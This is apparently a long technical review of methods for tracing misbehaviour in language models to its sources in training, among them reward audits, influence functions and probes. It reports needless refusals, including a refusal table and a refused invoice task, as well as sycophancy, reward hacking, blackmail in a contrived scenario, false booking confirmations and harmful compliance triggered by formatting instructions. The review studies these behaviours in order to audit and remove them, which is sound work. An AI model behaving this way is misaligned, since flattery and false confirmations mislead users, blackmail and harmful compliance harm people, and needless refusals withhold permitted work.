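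SFT also raised safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and care around trauma, in Olmo 3's order of priorities, and DPO lowered them again. The drop under DPO fits the finding that Olmo 3's preference data often rewards compliance with unsafe requests. The final RL stage barely changed the order but raised agreement with users' opinions more than DPO did, so finding no change on one test isn't enough to rule out a stage as a source of unwanted behaviour.

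### Are human preferences to blame?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in preference labels. An automatic grader rated each response on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

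They argue that this weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches flattery, because the preference for agreement is small and often strongest where the user is right. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit that description very well. Its gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

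The labels favour agreement, yet preference training often fails to make models more sycophantic. These results are compatible. Yang and colleagues also found that preference data favoured sycophancy: chosen responses scored higher than rejected ones on a sycophancy probe built for each of their three models. They give more weight to the volume of SFT data, which had 7 to 43 times as many examples with a similar average score. That comparison makes sense for SFT, where a model imitates its examples, but DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. That difference favoured sycophancy, but it may have been too small to matter, or other preferences in the same data may have counteracted it.

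Neither study rules out user feedback as a cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels they audited. Yang and colleagues observed pipelines that other people had built, and Olmo 3's preference labels came largely from heuristics and an automatic judge, not from users' clicks. Much of the SFT data was also written by stronger models that had gone through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have influenced the new models through the SFT data, and someone comparing the new models' checkpoints would attribute the effect to SFT.

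Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on automatic judges. They chose 20 attractive-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they had a language model write one grading rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of RL on a small Llama model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. At step 10, the gap had been 0.3 points. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The effect is small, but the rubric was the only thing that differed within each pair of runs, so there is little doubt that it caused the difference.

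Evidence from large commercial models also points to the early stages of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash given only SFT scored much like the released models on tests including ones for unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers caution against applying this to other model families, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. As one reader suggested, the result may simply mean that Gemini's RL did little for safety.

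### Finding the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins

A single RL stage can combine many rewards, so finding the stage may still leave many possible causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company narrowed these to one reward. Bhalla and colleagues modelled their planted goblin test on this case.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, but a bigger one with GPT-5.4 some months later prompted a second investigation.

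This time the team found that the goblins clustered in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A 78-fold difference is a strong clue, but it doesn't show that training was responsible. The prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Running the same user messages with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the difference in users. Repeating the test on a checkpoint from before the Nerdy training would show how much the prompt contributes by itself.

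Next, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. An auditor can do this for every reward in the mix:

uplift = average over tasks of (mean reward with the word − mean reward without it)

Comparing outputs within a task is essential. If a reward gives higher scores to stories than to physics answers, and goblins mostly appear in stories, a comparison pooled across tasks would show higher scores for outputs that mention goblins, even if mentioning them had no effect on the score.

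The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If creature words had no effect on the scores, this would happen in about half the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16, and chance would produce at least 16 about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly convincing for one reward chosen in advance. But if the team had compared ten rewards that creature words didn't affect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 13%, so an auditor should confirm the result on fresh outputs.

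The size of the uplift matters as well as its direction. Under the odds rule with β = 0.2, a reward gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds of a response by only 1.1, while a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by 7.4. If the measured gap is much too small to explain the observed rise, something else is probably contributing.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures or the playful writing around them. To find out, an auditor could make counterfactual pairs by replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary word. If the scores fall, the reward favours goblins. If they stay the same, it favours the playful style, and removing the word "goblin" from the data would leave that style in place.

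### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. The rate was much lower without the prompt, but both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, as one would expect if training strengthened a shared habit.

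In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of when a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. They used SFT to teach two small models four habits, including mentioning goblins and sycophancy. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. They measured each habit's narrowness, meaning how much more common it was under its training prompt than under others. Habits spread further when the training prompt put the model's internal activations close to those of its default assistant persona. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

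When the researchers first taught a model about goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under a specific one, the gap between that prompt and the others was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT if ordinary training data already contained goblins when a later model was trained with the Nerdy reward, though the experiment used SFT and OpenAI applied its reward through RL.

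Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread in RL experiments by adding a KL penalty that held a reference persona in place. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, with no loss of the accuracy gained from RL. A lab that rewards a special personality could try the same penalty on its default personality.

OpenAI describes a second route, through SFT. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the model began mentioning them more often. Some of its answers then became SFT data, so the model learned the habit again without any reward.

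### What would have made the case stronger

OpenAI's evidence fits together well, but all of it is observational. The parallel rise could have had a common cause, such as another reward in the same run that favoured whimsical language under every prompt. To settle the question, the company could train from the same earlier checkpoint in four ways:

| | SFT answers from models with the habit | SFT answers from a model without it |
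|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward on | Effect of both | Effect of the reward |
| Nerdy reward off | Effect of the SFT data | Baseline |

Setting the Nerdy reward's weight to zero would make the test slightly unfair, because every other reward would then count for more. The lab could instead shuffle the Nerdy scores among answers to the same task, which would keep the reward's weight and the spread of its scores but stop it from favouring goblins. Instead of training a full-sized model four times, the lab could do short runs on a smaller model, repeated with different random seeds. These would probably show whether the reward has an effect, though not how large the effect would be in ChatGPT.

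The right-hand column replaces the SFT answers instead of deleting them because deletion can miss their effect, as Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows. Gemini models sometimes deny that the year is 2026. Gemini 3 Flash developed this behaviour after SFT on 10,000 prompts with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the answers to the same prompts came from Olmo 3's training data. An automatic search found 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers with the Olmo answers for just those prompts removed the behaviour. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to cause it. An auditor who had only tried deletion would have wrongly concluded that the Gemini answers to those prompts were harmless.

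### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, but the drop is weak evidence that the company had found the cause. Even with an unchanged model, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if the 2.5% of responses that came from Nerdy had used creature words at the ordinary rate.

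GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its SFT data contained many examples of both words, and the team also found tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress them.

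Turning off a reward doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned from it, and later models can pick up the habit if they are trained on that model's answers. An investigation therefore has to finish before the next model's training data is final, which may be months before anyone can test that model. OpenAI had measured the rise in goblin mentions in November, and it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5 if it had compared the rewards then.

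A lab that records which model wrote each SFT answer, under which system prompt and with which rewards, can find every answer from an affected run within minutes and replace them all. Without these records, it has to search for suspicious words or rank examples by estimated influence.

### From goblins to flattery

The goblin case shows that this kind of tracing can work, but the behaviour was very easy to detect. A text search finds every mention of goblins, and very few answers have a reason to include one. The same search can measure the trend, sort the outputs for the reward comparison and filter the data. False reassurance has no such identifying word, so each of those steps would depend on a classifier that makes mistakes.

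Suppose false reassurance appears in 0.1% of responses and rises by 175%, as mentions of goblins did, to 0.275%. A classifier catches 80% of the real cases but also flags 2% of harmless responses. The share of responses it flags rises from 2.08% to 2.21%, an increase of less than 7%, which a lab could easily dismiss as noise. Only about a tenth of the flagged responses are real cases, so a comparison of rewards would also show only about a tenth of the true gap. Having people or a stronger model check the flagged responses would recover most of the signal, but this is extra work that the goblins did not require.

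Flattery may also have more than one source. The goblin behaviour could be traced to one reward because that reward applied to only one personality. Thumbs-up clicks, paid raters and an automatic judge might each favour flattery a little, in every kind of conversation. No part of the traffic would stand out, and removing any one signal might change too little to measure. The lab would then have to shuffle all the suspected signals at once and restore them one at a time.

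Finally, someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can trace it. People reported the goblins because they were so strange. To find problems that a keyword search can't, OpenAI has AI judges check past conversations in which the user's mood worsened for anything the model did wrong. This should help with faults that annoy or upset people, but much less with flattery or false reassurance.

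## Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples

An auditor who has found the training stage responsible for a behaviour may still have several hundred thousand examples to search. Data attribution ranks those examples by how much each contributed to the behaviour. The lab can then read, correct or remove the highest-ranked ones.

Published results conflict. In one experiment, removing 8% of the preference pairs eliminated most of a harmful behaviour. In another, removing a selected quarter of the training examples usually worked no better than removing a random quarter. The outcome seems to depend on how many examples could have produced the behaviour, and on whether the model had already learned it before that stage of training.

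### Four ways to score an example

The most direct method would be to retrain the model once without each example, but for 378,000 preference pairs that means 378,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The formula, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it, is:

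influence of example z on behaviour f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters. The behaviour f must be a number that varies smoothly with θ, such as the average log-probability the model gives to a set of flattering answers. Its gradient, ∇f, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise f fastest. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z, and the minus sign is there because training moves against the loss gradient. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over the whole dataset curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks an example's effect in directions where a change would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

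Suppose a model has only two parameters, and raising either one increases flattery equally. Example A pushes the first parameter up with a force of 2, and example B pushes the second up with a force of 0.5. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, A's influence is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 and B's is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. B has more influence despite its weaker push because the rest of the data does little to constrain the second parameter.

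A positive influence means that giving z slightly more weight should increase the behaviour. Removing z from a dataset of N examples should therefore change the behaviour by about −influence ÷ N. The estimate assumes a tiny change in weight, so it may be inaccurate for removing 30,000 examples.

Nobody can compute H exactly for a model with billions of parameters. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, builds it from much smaller matrices. Cheaper gradient methods leave H out and measure only whether an example and the target behaviour pull the parameters in similar directions:

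gradient similarity = cosine of the angle between ∇L(z) and ∇L(target answers)

In the two-parameter model, this would give A and B the same score.

Activation probes avoid gradients altogether. They score each example by how far its activations point along v, the probe's direction for the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how such scores relate to influence functions. Their own method keeps the formula but replaces f with the strength of a concept in the activations, so it measures influence on sycophancy in general instead of on one sycophantic answer. If H is then replaced by the identity matrix, and the links between parameters and activations are simplified in the same way, the score becomes roughly:

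score = v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

Dropping the second term makes the method even faster, because the model no longer has to generate its own answers. But the score can then flag examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway, and the model learns little from those. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds without the second term, 142 seconds with both terms, and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, which was about the same as with ordinary influence functions. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions exclude computing the inverse Hessian.

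In the fourth method, a language model reads each example and rates how likely it is to teach the behaviour. This judge needs no access to the trained model, but it can only catch what is visible in the text. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that a judge picked out harmful examples more accurately when it also received signals designed to predict misalignment.

### Checking a ranking by retraining

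All four methods produce a ranking even when no single example matters much. To test a ranking, a lab removes or relabels the examples at the top, retrains from the same checkpoint, and measures the behaviour again. It also needs to do the same with an equal number of random examples, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour by itself.

Influence functions have a mixed record on such tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that they performed relatively poorly across a range of tasks, and suggested that earlier successes reflected the particular cases studied. Some benchmarks test whether the scores predict how retrained models will behave, and others test whether known supporting examples rank first. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), these benchmarks differ in so many other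 ways that nobody can tell why their results conflict. A lab with a particular fault to fix can test the ranking on that fault without resolving the dispute.

### A harmful habit in Olmo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the best success so far. It studied Olmo 2, an earlier generation of Ai2's open models. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with many of them, but only when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In one example, adding the limit raised compliance from 0% to 95%. Nobody had planted this fault, and it was even stronger in the larger Olmo 2 model.

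The researchers built a probe for the habit in four steps:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled answers from the SFT and DPO checkpoints, with and without formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests where only the DPO checkpoint complied, and only with the instruction.
2. They ran both checkpoints' answers to these requests through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations on the refusal from those on the compliant answer. The mean of the 150 differences was the probe.
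3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs used in DPO, they subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and the probe.

Adding the probe direction to the SFT model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. This is good evidence that the probe represented the habit of complying under that condition, not harmfulness in general. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Many of those prompts also gave detailed instructions about tone and format.

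| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping a pair should have a stronger effect than removing it, because removal only ends the pair's push towards compliance, while swapping reverses it. Swapping also did slightly more damage, with a small drop in mathematics scores. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

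The 84% figure calls for caution. Twenty language models wrote the responses in the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri used four rankings to pick the four worst models. Each ranking gave a different set, and 84% was the best of the four results. It came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 examples of the habit and keeps the highest similarity. If all twenty models contributed equally, removing four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the other two changes. A lab repeating this should compare the result with that of removing four source models at random.

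Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses in each pair. The probe also gave the largest reduction when the team removed 30,000 pairs. The judge and the gradient method did better when the team removed 3,000, the smallest number it tried, so a lab that can read only a few thousand pairs might prefer one of those.

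The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. That required sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests from two checkpoints, with and without an instruction, and a language model graded all 3.2 million answers. The judge cost about $500 for 756,000 responses, so at the same rate the grading alone would cost around $2,100, though shorter answers would cost less to grade. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, so it also depends on this work. A lab that already had a set of examples of the fault would avoid most of the expense.

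### Filtering that did nothing in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected similar success with SFT data but reported the opposite in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They started from Olmo 3 after its mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code and instruction-following. To save money, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, on a 1% sample of about 25,000 SFT examples.

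They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during SFT: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Apart from refusal, hardly any behaviour fell more than it did when random examples were removed. The one large drop among these, in citing ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

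The model's habit of telling people their feelings are valid is the hardest result to explain. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 documents, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The team removed 2,500 documents chosen for their influence on this behaviour, but the model still told people their feelings were valid as often as before. They also deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the model used bold text in just as many answers.

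A broken method could produce results like these, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on a behaviour whose cause they had planted themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed the 6,000 top-ranked examples.

| What they removed | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
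|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random examples | 50% | 13.9% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Top-ranked by activation change | 68% | 6.1% |
| Top-ranked by probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Top-ranked by judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC caught slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method, but removing the examples it flagged left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a method catches therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them.

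The planted test was much easier than the real task, because half the data came from one conspicuously bad source. It shows that the methods can find a concentrated cause, but not that they could find 50 documents in 25,000. The trained model was also a weak assistant, giving usable answers in that role 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. Some of the measured behaviours may therefore have become more common because the model began to stay on task, and that increase would remain whichever examples were removed.

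### Why a behaviour can survive filtering

Attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. Google DeepMind points out that they therefore suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not ones that any large enough part of the data would cause. Suppose a model picks up a habit after about 500 examples that support it. If the dataset contains 600 such examples, removing the 300 strongest will prevent the habit. If it contains 10,000, removing 2,500 leaves fifteen times the number needed, so the model will still pick up the habit even if the method ranks the examples perfectly.

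The researchers offer several explanations for why so many examples might support the same behaviour:

- Mild versions of the behaviour may remain after filtering and teach the stronger version.
- The answers may carry the trait in patterns that have nothing to do with its subject, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning.
- The remaining examples may still suggest the kind of assistant that would behave this way.
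- The prompts may cause the behaviour or leave it undetermined, so that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- Pretraining may have fixed the behaviour so firmly that no SFT data would change it.

They tested these explanations in the experiments that traced Gemini's date confusion to its SFT answers. Those experiments also measured blackmail in a contrived scenario and distress when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. Blackmail, like date confusion, was much rarer after training on Olmo 3's answers than on Gemini's. This makes the answers the main cause of both and counts against the explanations based on prompts and pretraining. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, since it normally requires the model writing the answers and the model learning from them to share a starting point, and these two models did not. The experiments don't distinguish mild versions of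 the behaviour from an implied persona. Distress, by contrast, fell when the team changed the prompts and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

Blackmail seems to have come with a general tendency to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers on the 540 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play removed the blackmail, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Role-play examples were not the only cause, since using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts with refusals, under 1% of the data, also made blackmail more common in a model otherwise trained on Olmo's answers.

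Luo and colleagues found the same advantage for replacement in a more systematic comparison. For each of four small models, they used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the SFT data, looking for examples that affected whether the model admits it can't answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the responses to admit ignorance made the models admit it more often, and rewriting them to give an answer had the opposite effect. Both kinds of rewriting worked better on the influential examples than on random ones.

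The results for safety refusals were similar but less clear-cut. On one benchmark of harmful requests, rewriting influential answers as refusals raised the safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random ones left it at 0.80. But when answers were rewritten to comply, random examples lowered the score on that benchmark nearly as much as the most influential ones. Rewriting answers as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on those fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

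A lab that finds suspicious examples should usually correct them instead of deleting them. To correct them, it has to know what a good answer looks like, which is simple for a refusal and harder for a reply to someone in distress.

### Which bad examples cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a convenient subject for attribution because researchers know which data causes it and can test whether some bad examples do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment twelve times with different random seeds, so these modest differences are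 probably real.

A training example's harmfulness was an imperfect guide to its influence on misalignment. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC influence scores, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as effectively. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these traits explained only part of their effect, and filtering by a language model's ratings of them worked less well than filtering by influence.

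The rankings also transferred poorly. When the researchers retrained the same model with another seed, the two sets of influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. A list of dangerous examples computed for one model may therefore be a poor guide for a later one.

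Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on mixtures of harmless data and bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or faulty mathematics. It separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions did. The fast probes did about as well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice did. On mathematical mistakes, the simplest probe sometimes failed completely, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious. A lab that suspects an indirect cause should use a gradient-based method, despite the extra computation.

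The team also tried real data, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a small model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the simplest probe rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. Less training might by itself explain part of the lower malice score, so the useful comparison is with a random 5%.

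Attribution is most attractive where reading the data can't help. In experiments on subliminal learning, one model is trained to love a certain animal and then writes plain sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find the numbers responsible. For a preference for dogs in one Qwen model, the top tenth of tokens ranked by EK-FAC had as strong an effect as the whole dataset. The method worked much less well for elephants. Rankings of whole examples were less reliable than rankings of tokens, and on Olmo 3 they were close to useless for two of the three animals. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

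A training example can also score highly because it resembles the behaviour, even if it does not cause it. Training on the web documents that Vetter and colleagues selected strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably cause misalignment. After training on question-and-answer pairs written from such documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the content and the form of the text evidently contributed to the misalignment.

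### Deciding whether attribution is worth trying

Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT "taught" the model some of the behaviours they studied and "elicited" others that it already had. A lab can test which of these happened before it ranks training examples.

In one test, the researchers cut off the finished model's responses just before the behaviour appeared and had the earlier checkpoint continue them. The checkpoint often produced most of the seven behaviours too, so those were present before SFT. The exceptions were refusing requests and validating feelings.

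Another test is to train the earlier checkpoint on something unrelated. When Rosser and Lee used only coding problems, the model still leaned liberal and presented both sides, but refusal didn't increase. They then added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, and refusal came back. If a behaviour appears after training on coding problems, searching for the examples that taught it is probably a waste of money. The lab would do better to replace answers on a large scale or penalise the behaviour directly.

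These tests give stronger evidence against using attribution than for it. SFT appeared to have taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering didn't reduce this behaviour. When the team started from a checkpoint before mid-training, removing 10% of the data did reduce it somewhat, which suggests that mid-training had already contributed to the behaviour.

The clearest successes on faults nobody planted both involve refusals. A refusal is easy to recognise, and preference data often pairs it with a response that complies, so each pair gives a clear training signal. Flattery, by contrast, comes in degrees and can accompany good advice. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that Blank and colleagues found sycophancy spread so widely through a set of preference data that a probe couldn't filter it out without removing much of the data. Bhalla and colleagues had similar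 trouble removing flattery about physics.

### Tracing behaviour learned from rewards

Most of this evidence comes from SFT and DPO, where the examples exist before training starts. In RL, the policy generates its own responses as it learns. Nautiyal tested whether attribution still works in RL by planting the cause of a behaviour in a small Qwen model's training. A nonsense word in the prompt was meant to trigger another nonsense word in the reply. A short round of SFT introduced the habit, and then some responses containing the second word received a reward bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps.

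The bonus increased the behaviour. In a closely matched setup, removing the boosted responses and retraining reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random responses had no effect. The attribution methods found boosted responses more than four times as often as chance, but ranking responses by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well.

This is because the RL algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and learns only when their rewards differ. The planted bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the steps where the model was learning, regardless of what it learned. Among those early steps, no method did meaningfully better than random selection. When Nautiyal scored individual responses, the results changed between training runs, and even between two batches of responses from the same model. Only the gradient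 of the nonsense word gave a consistent signal, which fits the better results for tokens in the work on subliminal learning. This is one experiment on a very small model, but any lab that claims to have traced an RL behaviour to particular responses should show that its method beats gradient size alone.

For user feedback, it is probably better to trace the fault in two stages. The lab first finds which reward favours the behaviour, as OpenAI did for the goblins, and then looks for the labels that taught the reward model to favour it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for the second stage. The auditor supplies a small set of correctly labelled pairs, such as pairs in which the better answer doesn't flatter, and calculates which training pairs make the reward model worse at predicting their labels. Compressing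 each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes makes this practical for large datasets.

In one study, researchers flipped about 4% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour sycophantic responses. Influence scores identified the flipped pairs with an AUC of 0.711, better than GPT-4o or the other detectors tested. For labels flipped to favour long responses, the AUC was 0.8. About 50 correctly labelled pairs were enough for the method to work, but they had to resemble the training data. With correctly labelled pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

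An AUC of 0.711 still means many false alarms. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the flipped pairs also flags about 22% of the unflipped pairs, and only one in eleven flagged pairs is actually flipped.

The method did better at the very top of the ranking. Min and colleagues applied it to the original dataset, with no planted errors, to look for labels that favoured length over quality. People who checked the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correctly labelled and 15 too close to call. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. Automatically swapping the labels on all 100 suspicious pairs would fix 47 mistakes but introduce 38 new ones.

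## Testing the trained model and the audit itself

The earlier steps start from something the lab can already examine, such as a signal, a dataset or a known behaviour. But a trained model can have habits that none of those steps predicted, so the auditor has to test the model itself, mostly on conversations unlike the ones that produced the feedback. The lab also needs evidence that its audit would catch a real fault, because a clean result means little if the method rarely finds anything.

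### Leaving the rewarded setting

Suppose thumbs-up clicks have rewarded a model for praising business plans. The auditor can change that setting in several ways.

| What changes | Example | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user shares a weak short story | Undeserved praise |
| Task | A programmer asks for a review of faulty code | Bugs left unmentioned |
| What would please the user | A booking fails and only the model can see the error | False confirmation |
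| Information about the user | A stored note describes the user as easily hurt | Flattery that depends on the note |
| Everything | Questions unrelated to advice or feedback | Malicious or illegal suggestions |

The checkpoint from before feedback training should get the same prompts for comparison. Detecting a small change requires a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a lab needs about 2,300 responses from each checkpoint. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they did not detect the shift in endorsement caused by users who wanted validation.

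The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, with labels such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The new format barely affected a Qwen model from another developer. An auditor who runs every honesty test in one format may be measuring the effect of that format, so each test needs to be run in several.

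The paper's title refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The examples in a chunk often share accidental features, such as formal vocabulary, and a model can learn to treat those features as cues for the behaviour.

### Searching for odd behaviour

Nobody can list every such cue in advance. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that needs only the ability to send a model prompts. The auditor describes a fault, such as contradicting users who are right. The search then combines features of prompts, such as being in Russian or being about cars, from a list that a language model extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts:

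1. Pick up to five features at random and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge score each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
4. Weight each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, then use these weights to pick features for the next round.

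If financial vocabulary appears in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. The search picks it four times as often as a feature that appears in one kept prompt with a score of 60. The team typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each one tends to settle on a particular kind of prompt.

Some results were bizarre. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers.

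The table shows the percentage of each search's 75 final prompts that produced the fault.

| Model | Needless code | Ignores distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
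| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

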